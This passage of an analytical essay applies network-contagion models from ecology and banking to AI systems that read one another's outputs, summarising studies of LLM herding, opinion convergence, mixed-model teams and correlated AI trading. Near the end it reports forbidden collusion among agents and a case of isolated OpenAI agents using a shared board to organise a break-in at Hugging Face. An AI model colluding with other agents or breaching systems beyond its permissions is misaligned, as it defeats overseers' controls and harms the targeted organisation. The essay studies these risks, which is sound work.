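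The result also depends on keeping each bank's total lending fixed as it gains borrowers. If total lending grew faster than the number of borrowers, more links would always increase the danger. In their model of organisations that own shares in one another, Elliott, Golub and Jackson (2014) therefore treat the number of partners an organisation has and how much it depends on them as separate quantities. Abduraimova (2017), in *Financial Contagion and Network Structure*, lists this model among those in which adding links can raise the risk at some levels of connection and lower it at others.

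When organisations have very few partners each, they form small separate clusters, so a failure can't travel far. With a moderate number, it can reach most of the network. With many, no single partner is important enough to bring another down. Deeper dependence makes a partner's failure more harmful to an organisation, but it also makes the organisation less sensitive to losses on its own investments. A simulated bank with 4% capital can survive the failure of every borrower if it lends 3% of its assets to others. If it lends 20%, it needs at least five borrowers to survive the failure of one, and if it lends 40%, it needs at least ten.

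### Large losses and the case for modularity

Whether links help also depends on the size of the loss. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) compares a ring, in which each bank owes money to only one other, with a complete network, in which each bank owes equal amounts to all the others. Suppose each of five banks has 10 to spare after paying its depositors, who must be paid first, and owes other banks much more than that. If one bank loses 35, it absorbs 10 and falls 25 short on its debts to other banks.

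In the ring, the next bank absorbs 10 of the shortfall and fails to repay 15. The bank after that absorbs 10 and fails to repay 5, which the fourth bank can cover, so three banks fail. In the complete network, the four other banks lose 6.25 each and survive. But a loss of 60 exceeds the 50 that the five banks can absorb together, so every bank fails in both networks. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the complete network changes from the most stable to one of the least stable exactly when the loss exceeds what the banks can absorb together.

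For losses above that point, they find that a network does better if some of its banks have only weak links to the rest. This is modularity, the division of a network into parts with many links inside them and few between them. May's comparison of random systems with 12 species had shown a similar benefit. If the banks are split into a group of three and a group of two, with no loans between the groups, a loss of 60 in the larger group can ruin only three banks. Splitting them makes the outcome worse for the smaller loss, because the three banks have only 30 to spare and the other two can't help them.

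| How the five banks lend to one another | Banks that fail after a loss of 35 | Banks that fail after a loss of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 3 | 5 |
| Complete network | 1 | 5 |
| Two separate groups, loss in the group of three | 3 | 3 |

Haldane and May recommend both diversity and modularity. They cite the Volcker rule, a US measure to separate risky trading from other banking, as an example of modularity. They also favour central clearing, which replaces a web of direct contracts with contracts through one central institution. This simplifies the network, but the institution must be extremely robust because its failure would affect everyone.

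Modularity has another drawback if banks share fraud verdicts instead of lending money. Suppose our five banks share verdicts only within a group of three and a group of two. A false alarm can then lead at most three banks to freeze an honest exporter's accounts. But a correct warning about a criminal also stays within the group, so the criminal can move to a bank in the other group.

### A warning against policy by analogy

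*Nature* published a warning against Haldane and May's article in the same issue. In *Proposing policy by analogy is risky*, the physicist Neil Johnson compares models like theirs to a paper plane, which can help explain how real planes fly but not why two passengers paid very different fares. His main objection is that a tiny change in what counts as a member of the network, a link or an infection can reverse the result. Financial links can also change as fast as the institutions they connect, which standard models of food webs and disease don't allow for.

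Gai and Kapadia's comparison with disease illustrates the objection. In most disease models, extra contacts only give an infection more ways to spread. But in their banking model, extra borrowers also make each loan smaller, so more links can protect a bank. Someone who treated loans as infectious contacts would conclude that banks should always have fewer loans, which is wrong for small losses in the example above.

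Johnson wants modellers to test their models against financial data before suggesting policies. In a reply printed beside the warning, the economist Thomas Lux defends the comparison on the narrower grounds that different systems with similar patterns of connection may behave alike, and he argues that economists had neglected those patterns. He doesn't equate banks with predators and prey. The two positions are compatible because a pattern from ecology can suggest what to measure in a banking system, even though the measurements have to come from banks.

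### What the ecological terms would mean for AI

To apply May's condition to AI models, someone would have to decide what each of its terms means and then measure it. The table shows one way to define the terms for the five banks that share fraud verdicts.

| Term in ecology | Counterpart among the banks' models | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Models that fail on the same payments | Correlation between their errors on a common test |
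| Population size | How strongly a bank suspects an honest customer | The bank's fraud score for that customer |
| Link | One model reads another's verdict | Software logs and contracts |
| Interaction strength | How far one bank's score moves another's | Change one score in a test and rerun the other model |
| Self-regulation | How fast a bank corrects a false suspicion by itself | Time from a false alarm to its correction |

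Grouping models into "species" by how correlated their errors are works better than grouping them by provider, but these correlations vary by task. Two models may belong to the same species when they read invoices and to different species when they check identities.

Five banks have 20 possible links if each direction counts separately, so eight existing links would give a connectance of 0.4. Links are easy to count inside one bank but harder across the market. Each bank knows which outside verdicts its model uses, but it may not know that a data supplier bases a credit score on another bank's verdicts, which creates an indirect link.

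Measuring interaction strength requires an experiment, since two banks' scores may rise together only because both models saw the same suspicious invoice. A tester could take 1,000 past payments, raise bank A's fraud score for each customer from 20% to 80%, and leave everything else unchanged. If bank B's average score rises from 10% to 40%, it moves half as far as bank A's. This average can mislead if bank B's model ignores bank A's scores below 70% and freezes the account above that. May's theory describes small disturbances whose effects are proportional to their size, so it doesn't cover a sharp threshold like this. Acemoglu and colleagues note that thresholds change the results for banks too. The ring is very fragile when banks can default, but when all effects are proportional, it is as stable as any other network with equal totals.

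If the effects are roughly proportional, the banks can estimate whether false suspicion will fade. Suppose each bank's staff remove suspicion of an honest exporter at a rate of 0.5 per week, and each unit of suspicion at one bank adds m units per week at each of the other four. If all five banks start equally suspicious, their suspicion changes at a rate of 4m − 0.5 per week. At m = 0.1 it shrinks by about 10% a week, but at m = 0.15 it grows by about 10% a week. The banks could make it fade again by giving less weight to one another's scores or by correcting mistakes faster.

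In this example, suspicion at one bank always raises suspicion at the others, so all the effects have the same sign, and the relevant limit from ecology is the one for uniform reinforcement, not May's. The banks could add an opposing effect, for example an auditing model that reviews more of a bank's decisions as the bank freezes more accounts, and unfreezes the accounts it finds innocent. The auditing model would then limit frozen accounts as a predator limits its prey.

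Some of these signs would reverse if population size meant the number of customers each model serves. The models would then compete, since a customer gained by one is often lost by another, and the effects would be mostly negative. The same five models could have stable market shares while their treatment of an honest exporter is unstable. Johnson's warning applies here because whether an AI ecosystem is stable depends on which quantity has to return to normal.

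### Where the comparison breaks down

Bank losses and wrong verdicts also spread differently. A loss of 20 shared among four creditors costs each of them 5, but a wrong verdict sent to four banks reaches each of them in full. Adding recipients therefore doesn't weaken the error, but adding sources can, if the receiving bank limits the weight of each one. For example, if a bank freezes an account only when more than 20% of the verdicts it receives are "fraud", one false alarm is enough with four sources, but it takes three with ten. Gai and Kapadia's simulation uses the same arithmetic, so their model is a reasonable guide for banks that use such a rule, but a poor one for a bank that freezes an account after any warning.

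Copies of an AI model are also more alike than members of a species. Plants of one species usually differ genetically, so some may survive a disease that kills the rest. All copies of a model have the same parameters, so a payment that fools one will probably fool the others unless their instructions, other inputs or random choices differ. A model with a million copies is therefore no more robust than one with a hundred, whereas a large population usually protects a species against extinction.

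Evolution changes a species over generations, but a provider can replace a model for all its customers overnight. If the new version has a flaw, banks that have operated safely for years can start making the same mistake on the same day. A good update can remove a shared flaw just as quickly. Either update also makes earlier measurements of error correlation and interaction strength out of date. Banks that control when they update could switch on different days, so that a new flaw shows up at one bank before it reaches the rest.

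Engineers can also design the links between models, whereas ecologists can't choose what a predator eats. A bank can choose to receive the evidence behind a verdict as well as the verdict itself, or to ignore a warning that originally came from its own model. This makes theory more useful for setting limits, such as how much weight banks can give to one another's scores before false suspicion grows. Engineers have less control when AI agents choose which other agents to consult, because the agents can form links that no engineer planned.

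Finally, people can release a frozen account, cut a link or switch off a model. These steps protect the banks only if people act faster than the error spreads. Suspicion that grows by 10% a week takes about seven weeks to double, so a complaint has plenty of time to reach someone. Programs that exchange verdicts every second could freeze the exporter's accounts at all five banks before anyone noticed the first mistake. People can also make matters worse if they all react in the same way. In the financial crisis, bankers held on to cash to protect their own banks, which left other banks short of it.

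## How errors spread when models read one another's outputs

A bank that receives another bank's fraud verdict has to decide how much weight to give it. Ignoring the verdict would be a mistake if the other bank has its own evidence, but copying it can start a cascade. Errors can spread this way within seconds, even without shared training data or market prices.

### How sensible banks can all end up wrong

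Suppose each bank's model judges whether a new customer is honest, and half of new customers are honest. Each model's evidence points to the correct answer 70% of the time. If every bank uses a copy of the same model with the same evidence, they are all wrong about the same 30% of customers.

The banks now switch to different models whose evidence is independent. They decide in turn, and each sees the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. Each bank treats all the banks' evidence as equally reliable, and follows its own if the evidence is evenly split.

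Bank A follows its own evidence. Bank B does too, because its evidence either agrees with bank A's verdict or produces a tie. Later banks can therefore infer A's and B's evidence from their verdicts. If the two verdicts agree, bank C has two pieces of evidence on one side and at most one on the other, so it copies them regardless of its own evidence. Bank D learns nothing new from C's verdict, so it is in the same position as C and copies too, as does every later bank. If A and B disagree, their verdicts cancel out and bank C decides as if it were first.

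The first two banks are both right with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09. Otherwise they disagree and the process starts again, so the chance that a long queue of banks settles on the wrong answer is

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) = 15.5%.

Abhijit Banerjee published a theory of such herding in 1992. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch separately published another that year and called the herding an information cascade.

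Eleven banks that decide alone and then vote do better. Their majority is wrong when five or fewer of them are right, which has probability

Σ C(11, k) · 0.7ᵏ · 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ for k from 0 to 5, or 7.8%.

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k banks are right. The vote uses all eleven pieces of evidence, but a cascade begins as soon as one side leads by two, after which the later banks' evidence has no effect.

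The figure for the queue depends on how a bank breaks a tie. If bank B tosses a coin to break ties, it agrees with a correct bank A 85% of the time and with a mistaken one 65% of the time. The first two verdicts are then both right 59.5% of the time and both wrong 19.5% of the time, and the queue settles on the wrong answer 24.7% of the time.

Reading earlier verdicts is still sensible for each bank. With the original rule for ties, these are the results for five banks:

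| How the banks decide | Average chance that a bank is wrong | Chance that all five are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model with the same evidence | 30% | 30% |
| Different models, deciding in turn | 24% | 9% |
| Different models, deciding alone | 30% | 0.2% |

The banks with different models make fewer mistakes on average when they read one another's verdicts, but they become 37 times as likely to all be wrong at once. They are still much safer than banks that share one model.

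Variety matters most among the first models to decide. If the errors of the first two banks' models have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong 19.5% of the time, compared with 9% if their errors are independent. Once those two agree, a different model at bank C helps only if its evidence is strong enough to outweigh theirs, because otherwise bank C will copy them. Two matching verdicts, treated as independent, give odds of (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1. A model whose evidence is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, so it should override them and could stop an error from spreading.

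A bank can make a cascade much harder to stop by counting every verdict as separate evidence. After ten matching verdicts, it would put the odds that they are right at more than 4,700 to 1, even though the last eight banks only copied the first two. No ordinary piece of evidence would then outweigh those odds.

### Herding among copies of one model

Language models may not weigh other agents' choices as carefully as these imaginary banks do. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested this on a large scale in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They copied the design of Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs in several separate online "worlds". In some worlds, people could see how many others had downloaded each song.

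In an experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, each agent had an age, a country and favourite types of music. It saw the titles of 48 songs that an AI had just written, chose four, read their lyrics instead of listening to music, and recommended the ones it liked. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran one world in which 1,440 agents couldn't see each other's choices. They also ran 16 worlds of 720 agents each, in which every agent saw how many recommendations each song had so far. Eight of these worlds also listed the most recommended songs first.

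They measured how far each world departed from the isolated agents' choices with

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where pᵢ is song i's share of the recommendations in that world and qᵢ is its share among isolated agents. D is 0 if the shares are identical. If there were only two songs, which isolated agents liked equally, and 90% of recommendations went to one of them, D would be 0.37.

All 13 models followed the crowd. When agents saw only the counts, D was on average about nine times as large as for the people in Music Lab, and when popular songs also came first, it was about four times as large. Worlds with the same model and songs often ended with different favourites, whereas isolated agents rarely did. For every model, when popular songs came first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than the song's appeal to isolated agents did.

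People corrected themselves more reliably than the agents did. When Hashemi and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each world, people's later choices were closer to the isolated group's ranking than their earlier ones in 15 of 16 worlds. The agents' choices moved closer in some worlds and further away in others, and the average change was close to zero when popular songs came first. The agents might have corrected themselves in longer runs.

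More capable models herded less. The rank correlation between D and a model's score on a general capability index was −0.85 when popular songs came first and −0.55 when they did not. With popular songs first, GPT-5 departed from its independent choices about as much as people did, while Google's small Gemma 3 4B departed more than eight times as much. Today's strongest models may therefore herd less than most models in the experiment, at least on simple tasks. But models that herded less did not reliably correct herds that formed.

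The comparison with people is rough, because people heard the songs, chose how many to try and decided whether to download them. Taste in songs also has no right answer, so the experiment measured how far agents departed from independent judgement, not how often they were wrong.

Most importantly for the banks, every population used only one model. The agents had different tastes, but the same model determined how they all reacted to popularity, so the experiment can't show whether a second model would break up a herd, for instance by resisting the crowd or preferring different songs at the start.

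### What agents lose without talking to anyone

Agents' views can become more alike even if they never communicate. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) separated this drift from the effect of conversation. They gave 25 agents different occupations and starting opinions on one of four political questions, such as whether immigration should rise. The agents wrote down their views in each of ten rounds. In group runs, they read what other agents had written in the previous round. In solo runs, the same agents started from the same first statements but read only their own. A separate model scored each statement from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for).

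The average variance of the scores fell from 0.57 to 0.32 in the solo runs and to 0.11 in the group runs. More than half of the fall in the groups would therefore have happened without any conversation, but a researcher who had run only the groups would have attributed all of it to interaction.

Still, agents that conversed in groups ended with less varied opinions than the same agents alone in 98 of 108 comparisons. The groups also moved further from neutral on average, from 0.70 to 0.78, while the solo agents moved closer, to 0.60. In 53 groups, every agent that still had an opinion ended on the same side, although the two sides had started with equal numbers.

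Fadel and colleagues arranged the groups in three ways. When every agent read all the others, the variance fell by 86% on average. When each agent read about six others, mostly its neighbours on a ring, it fell by 70%. It fell by 82% when the agents formed two clusters with few links between them, so splitting the group did not reliably preserve the differences between agents. The researchers did not match the number of links exactly across the three arrangements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of arrangement.

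As in the song experiment, all the agents in a run used the same model, and the three models tested were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Part of the solo drift may be agents abandoning their assigned opinions for ones the model tends to produce. Agents built on different models might drift in different directions and so keep more variety, but the experiment did not include a mixed group.

### Mixed teams on problems with a score

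*The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) compared mixed teams of models with teams of copies of a single model. It used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now old, on 11 problems that a program can score, such as finding a short route through 100 cities. On most of these problems, a score of 0 means no better than a trivial solution and 1 means as good as the best known solution.

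Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini each scored highest on two of the six problems where their scores clearly differed. Claude scored 1.00 at packing circles into a square, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o, but only 0.21 on a problem about sets of numbers, where Gemini scored 0.61. A team of all three can therefore do well on more problems than three copies of any one model, if it keeps the best answer each time.

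Ann and colleagues then let the agents work together in several ways and compared the results with those of the same models working alone. In a chain, each agent revised the previous agent's solution. In a review, one agent solved the problem, another criticised the solution and a third improved it. In a debate, two agents criticised each other's solutions and a final step merged them. In the last method, three agents worked without seeing each other's solutions before a model merged them.

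The table shows the average change in score on eight problems. The last two columns leave out the Erdős overlap problem, in which the task is to find a function that overlaps as little as possible with shifted copies of itself.

| Method | Copies of one model | Mixed team | Copies, without Erdős | Mixed, without Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | +0.051 | −0.024 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Review | +0.044 | −0.035 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
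| Debate | +0.012 | −0.078 | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| Separate work, then merging | +0.012 | +0.016 | 0.00 | +0.01 |

Ann and colleagues conclude that reading full solutions helps teams made of copies of one model but harms mixed teams, because it removes the differences that made mixing worthwhile. If we exclude the Erdős problem, this contrast almost disappears for chains and reviews. The contrast remains when models debate, but the losses there came mainly from one other problem, on which both kinds of team did badly.

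The Erdős problem is unusual because GPT-4o gave the same constant function in every run. That trivial answer scored 0.71, far above the average for Claude or Gemini, and accounts for most of the measured advantage of mixed teams. In a separate test on three problems, mixed teams scored 0.188 higher than single-model teams. When Ann and colleagues left out the Erdős problem, the difference fell to 0.014, which could easily be chance.

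Each team's change is measured against its own independent work. Mixed teams started with an advantage because they could choose among more varied solutions, so a mixed team could lose part of that advantage, show a negative change, and still do better than a team of copies.

Ann and colleagues also report that agents' solutions converge within a single round once the agents read one another's solutions in full. In their clearest example, a mixed team debating the Erdős problem improved while its agents exchanged only criticisms and got worse after they read each other's full solutions. Their general measure gives less support for convergence. They report that the average distance between solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229 after interaction, but 0.229 is the figure for the method that merged separate work, the only one of the four that did not harm mixed teams. After debates, the distance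 was 0.312, almost the same as between independent solutions. The experiment shows that debate can erase a mixed team's advantage on some problems, but it does not show that convergence is the general reason.

Whether mixing models helped a debate also depended on how easy mistakes were to find. In one problem, the agents had to choose valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. Mixed debates produced a valid answer in all ten runs, compared with two of ten for copies of one model. In another, the agents had to find a large set of numbers in which no three are evenly spaced. Mixed debates never produced a valid answer, while copies did in six of ten runs. An agent can check a weight limit by adding up the weights, but it may have to search many combinations to find three evenly spaced numbers. At the banks, a second model might similarly be good at catching a payment that exceeds a customer's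 limit but poor at finding the flaw in a long argument that the customer is a fraudster.

### Mixed groups that generate ideas

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives more encouraging evidence about mixing. Groups of agents discussed a research topic and wrote a proposal, and this was repeated many times for each topic. The researchers then calculated the effective number of different proposals, which counts near-duplicates as less than one each. When five experts judged which of two sets of proposals was more varied, their judgments matched the measure in 87% of cases.

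Most groups used only DeepSeek-V3, in different roles. Chen and colleagues then gave the three agents different models: DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. When the agents played senior experts from different fields, mixing the models raised the effective number of proposals per topic from 2.2 to 2.9. When one agent led and two followed, it rose from 2.3 to 2.6, though that increase could be due to chance.

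Two comparisons gave opposite results for groups in which every model played a first-year doctoral student. On five topics, mixed groups produced slightly less variety than DeepSeek-V3 alone (2.6 against 2.8). On all 20 topics, mixed groups produced more variety on average (3.4 against 2.8), and they did so on 19 of the 20. The smaller test probably underestimated the mixed groups' variety, because it used 25 of their proposals per topic instead of 50, and fewer proposals usually contain fewer different ideas. The larger test is also better evidence because it compared both on the same 20 topics.

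These results don't show that mixing different models protects against groupthink, because Chen and colleagues did not compare the mixed groups with models that never communicated. Three such models might produce even more varied proposals. The study also measured variety between the final proposals of separate groups, not between the agents in one discussion. Likewise, if each bank runs its own group of models, the groups might reach different verdicts even if the models within each group always end up agreeing.

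### Whether mixed groups spread preferences more

Liu (2026) claims in *Contagion Networks* that models from different families pass on their preferences more strongly than copies of one model do. If so, variety could make the banks' models more alike. The experiment tested preferences for styles of reasoning, such as working step by step or relying on evidence.

Each of three agents starts with weights for five styles. In every round, an agent writes two answers in two styles, and another agent picks the better one. The winning style's weight rises by 8%, the losing style's falls by 4%, and all the weights are then rescaled to add up to one. After 20 rounds, Liu measures the judging agent's influence as the size of the change in the weights divided by their original size.

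Liu puts these numbers in a matrix with a 1 for each agent's influence on itself, and treats a largest eigenvalue above 1 as the sign of a cascade. But if each of three agents influences each of the others by g, that eigenvalue is 1 + 2g, so any influence at all puts it above 1. Liu accepts that passing the test is nearly automatic and recommends removing the 1s from the matrix. Without them, the largest eigenvalue is 0.39 for three copies of a DeepSeek model and 0.30 for a mixture of GPT-4o, a DeepSeek model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both are well below 1, so neither group passes the corrected test for a cascade, and the mixed group scores lower.

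The claim about mixed families depends on comparisons that changed more than the models. Liu compares copies of one model that influence each other in a chain with a mixed group in which every agent influences every other. The claim that influence between families is three to five times as strong relies on an earlier experiment by Liu.

The measure counts any movement in the weights, even away from what the judging agent prefers, so it can't distinguish influence from chance. When Liu replaced the judges with coin tosses, the weights moved by 0.169 on average, compared with 0.149 for the real judges in the mixed group. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that mixed families spread preferences more, and it is too noisy to show that they spread them less.

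Mixing models may also weaken cooperation that developers have forbidden. In an experiment in *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026), groups that mixed two models colluded less than the weighted average of groups that used only one of them. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported a real case of forbidden cooperation, in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used a shared message board to organise a break-in at Hugging Face.

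### Ways to share verdicts without copying them

A simple precaution against cascades is for each bank to record its own verdict before reading anyone else's. If five banks with independent evidence do this and then follow the majority, they are wrong 16.3% of the time, close to the 15.5% calculated for an endless queue of banks that read one another's verdicts. With seven banks, the rate falls to 12.6%. The majority can be wrong more often if the models share blind spots or if weak models outvote a strong one.

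The experiments give only weak support for having models work separately first. In Ann and colleagues' tests, separate work followed by merging was the only one of the four methods that did not lower a mixed team's average score. But the merging model mostly copied the best solution instead of combining several, and it could identify the best one because it saw their scores, which a bank would not have when a payment arrives.

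Having agents work separately at first may also fail to keep later discussion varied. Chen and colleagues tested groups whose agents wrote down their ideas before reading anyone else's. When all the agents were copies of DeepSeek-V3 playing senior researchers, these groups' final proposals were less varied on all 20 topics than those of groups that talked from the start (an effective number of 2.7 versus 3.1). The difference was negligible when the agents played students.

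Fadel and colleagues tried to protect variety during the discussion itself. In their most effective method, they hid the agents' names, merged nearly identical arguments and reminded agents that the number of arguments on a side is not a reason to agree. Each agent also gave its view twice, with the arguments in opposite orders, and could change its mind only if both answers moved the same way. After ten rounds, the variance was 0.23, compared with 0.11 without the method, so the method prevented about half of the loss that conversation otherwise caused. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because the model that scored opinions also decided which changes the method allowed. Most groups still lost half of their original variety, only about one round later than they did without the method.

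Merging identical arguments would help the banks avoid one mistake, counting the same evidence several times. If banks B, C and D all froze an account because of bank A's warning, bank E should count the warning and the three freezes as one piece of evidence. It can do that only if each verdict comes with a record of where its evidence originated.

The banks could also train or instruct their models to resist other models' opinions. But in a comparison of 23 models that Hashemi and colleagues cite, methods that made a model better at resisting wrong answers from others generally also made it less likely to accept right ones. If a bank teaches its model to ignore false alarms about honest exporters, the model may also ignore a correct warning about a criminal.

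## Models that act on a shared market or road

Even if a bank stops its models from reading other banks' verdicts, a shared market can still link them to the other banks' models. Suppose the five banks also use AI models to manage their bonds. Bank A's model sells some bonds, which lowers the price. Bank B's model has no information about bank A's, but it sells as well because its own bonds have lost value. The price falls further, and bank C's model reacts to that. The price therefore couples the models even though they exchange no messages. Bank B can't ignore the price as it could a message, because the price is what its bonds would sell for.

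Trading formulas led investors to sell together long before language models existed. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) describes two episodes. By October 1987, investors had put $60–90 billion of shares under portfolio insurance, a formula that limits losses by selling as prices fall. When the market fell that month, a handful of institutions did much of the selling. In August 2007, separate funds that picked shares by statistical methods turned out to hold similar positions, and they sold together to reduce their borrowing.

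### Why the average reaction matters

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, describe a simple market in which N agents trade one asset. The asset has a true value F, and its price in round t is Sₜ. In each round, the price moves by the average of the agents' actions:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + (1/N)·Σ aᵢ.

They split each agent's action into two parts:

aᵢ = λᵢ(F − Sₜ₋₁) + rᵢ.

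The first, corrective part is the gap between the true value and the price, multiplied by λᵢ, the strength of agent i's reaction to that gap. The second part, the residual rᵢ, covers everything else, such as a response to a recent trend or to gloomy news. If the asset is worth $120 and costs $100, an agent with λ = 0.5 pushes the price up by $10, plus or minus its residual.

Subtracting the new price from F gives the new gap. As long as the true value stays the same,

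new gap = (1 − λ̄) × old gap − r̄,

where λ̄ is the agents' average reaction and r̄ is their average residual. The table shows what happens to a gap of $20 if the residuals are zero. A negative gap means that the price is too high.

| Average reaction | The gap is multiplied by | Gap after one, two and three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −10, 5, −2.5 |
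| 2.5 | −1.5 | −30, 45, −67.5 |

The gap shrinks if the average reaction is between 0 and 2. Above 2, the agents overshoot by more than the original error, so the gap grows with each correction. It also grows if the average is negative, which means the agents mostly sell when the asset is too cheap.

Variety doesn't reduce overreaction if the agents' average reaction stays the same. Five agents with reactions of 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5 produce the same price as five copies of an agent with a reaction of 2.5. Replacing two of those copies with agents that don't react at all would lower the average to 1.5 and shrink the gap. Having all five copies trade 40% less would have the same effect, so the improvement comes from the new agents' caution rather than from variety.

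Variety can reduce the average residual, but only down to the part that the agents share. If the average residual is independent from one round to the next, the long-run variance of the gap is

Var(r̄) / [λ̄(2 − λ̄)].

The denominator has the same form as the one in Loreau and de Mazancourt's formula for biomass, with the average reaction in place of the growth rate. When the average reaction is 1, the gap has the same variance as the average residual. When it is 1.9, the gap's variance is 5.3 times as large. Making the models more varied can shrink the numerator, but it changes the denominator only if it changes the average reaction.

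### Whether better models trade more alike

Ross and colleagues measured how similar the residuals of real models are. They gave seven language models 64 market scenarios that varied the gap, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers per scenario, used a regression to remove the model's reaction to the gap, and correlated the residuals for each of the 21 pairs of models.

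Pairs of models with higher scores on general ability tests had more similar residuals. Ability and shared provider together accounted for 47% of the variation in similarity between pairs with one measure of ability and 58% with another. Ability was a strong predictor with both measures, but the effect of a shared provider was too small to distinguish from chance. Averaging the residuals of a very large group of such models would still leave about half the variance of a single model's residual.

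Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more providers does not address the main cause of correlated behaviour, but their evidence on providers is thin. The paper lists eight models, two each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its 21 pairs come from seven of them. Whichever seven these are, only three pairs share a provider. The pairs are also not independent results, because each model appears in several of them.

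The link with ability is more believable because Kim et al. and Goel et al. found something similar in exam answers. But part of it may come from weak models giving erratic answers, which don't correlate strongly with anything. The measured correlation also depends on the baseline, as Jo et al. showed for exam questions. Ross et al. removed only the reaction to the gap, so two models that both respond sensibly to an analyst's report count as correlated. They acknowledge that a residual can be a well-reasoned response.

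### Markets with good and bad information

Ross and colleagues then let language models trade in a simulated market for 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later dropped to 90. Each market contained one type of language model and a varying share of "noise traders", which bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the true value as language models replaced more of the noise traders.

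This table shows the results for markets that contained only language models:

| Model | Reaction to the gap (λ) | Average pricing error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, left the largest error because it traded most cautiously. Here λ measures the size of the agents' orders per dollar of gap. How far the price moves also depends on the market's sensitivity to orders, δ, so the gap changes by a factor of 1 − δλ̄. Stronger reactions reduced the error in this simulation, which suggests that the models were not yet overreacting.

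The same models could overreact in a market with less trading, where each order moves the price further. With λ̄ = 1.5 and δ = 0.5, three-quarters of the gap closes each round. With δ = 1.5, the multiplier is −1.25, so the gap reverses direction and grows by a quarter each round. A model that steadies the market for government bonds might therefore unsettle the market for a small company's shares.

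In the last experiment, every agent received eight comments per round. When the comments were ordinary and pointed in different directions, the language models still improved pricing. In other runs, all eight comments falsely claimed that the agents' estimate of the true value was 25–30% too high and told them to trade on a lower one. The pricing error then rose with the share of language models, and markets with no random traders had five to seven times the error of markets with only random traders. Every order the models placed pushed the price towards the true value when the comments were ordinary, but only 68% of the Gemini model's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so when the comments were false.

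In the formula, the false comments change the value that agents aim for, so the price settles at the average of the agents' beliefs, weighted by how strongly each one reacts. Suppose the true value is 100 and five equally reactive agents all believe it is 70. The price settles at 70. If two of them ignore the comments and aim for 100, it settles at 82. A different model helps if it rejects the false information, and it helps more if it reacts strongly.

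Ross and colleagues never put different types of model in the same market, so they did not test the effect of mixing them. They argue that mixing would not help because all the agents read the same comments, but this assumes the comments mislead every type of model equally. Their results suggest otherwise, since Gemini traded in the right direction much more often than Sonnet. The experiment also resembles the false entry in the company register more than a flaw shared by several models, because the comments contained a wrong value and an instruction to use it.

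### When automated selling matters more than opinions

Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated a market in which AI agents manage people's savings. Each agent forms views on the shares of 20 large US companies, trades on them, and checks its client's risk every day. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when the market becomes volatile, and 30% halve their holdings when the client has lost 15%. The agents follow simple rules and are not language models. Kohli set the similarity between different providers' views using an estimate from Ross and colleagues.

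The main measure is the size of the worst falls. It is the five-day fall in the market, caused by the agents' own trades, that is exceeded only 1% of the time. When agents managed 5% of the market and one provider served about 80% of them, this fall was 1.4%. Kohli then tried several ways to reduce it:

| Change | Effect on the size of the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | +0.2% (± 5) |
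| Views that depend more on the individual client | +6% (± 3) |
| A large amount of random noise in each agent's views | +12% (± 4) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (± 6) |
| Different settings for each agent's risk rules | −52% (± 6) |
| A limit on the agents' trading when their combined orders are large | −35% (± 4) |
| The last three changes together | −63% (± 4) |

The last combination had no measurable cost to clients.

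Adding providers made almost no difference because the agents' views mostly led them to move money between companies. An agent that likes one share buys it and sells others, which barely moves the market as a whole. The whole market falls only when many agents sell shares and hold the cash at the same time, and in this simulation the risk rules make them do so.

This result follows largely from the assumptions that models normally rank shares differently but rarely rate shares in general poorly, and that changing provider leaves the risk rules as they were. If each provider's model determined when to cut risk, ten providers might bring ten different rules, and adding providers would then also spread out the selling.

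Kohli's test of false information shows how much the first assumption matters. When one provider's model became too pessimistic about shares for five days, the market fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of the agents, 0.67% if it served 40%, and 0.19% if it served 10%. When the same error affected every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% however the agents were divided among them. Using many providers therefore limits the damage from a fault in one model, though it also creates more places for a fault to occur. It does not limit the damage from a false report that affects every model.

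Different settings for the risk rules helped a great deal, although different reaction strengths made no difference in the simpler market above. The reason is that these rules have thresholds, so varying them changes how many agents sell on the same day. Suppose each of the five banks sells once the price has fallen by a certain amount, and each sale lowers the price by another half a point:

| Initial fall | Final fall if all banks sell at 10% | Final fall if they sell at 6%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 14% |
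|---|---|---|
| 7% | 7% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 11.5% |

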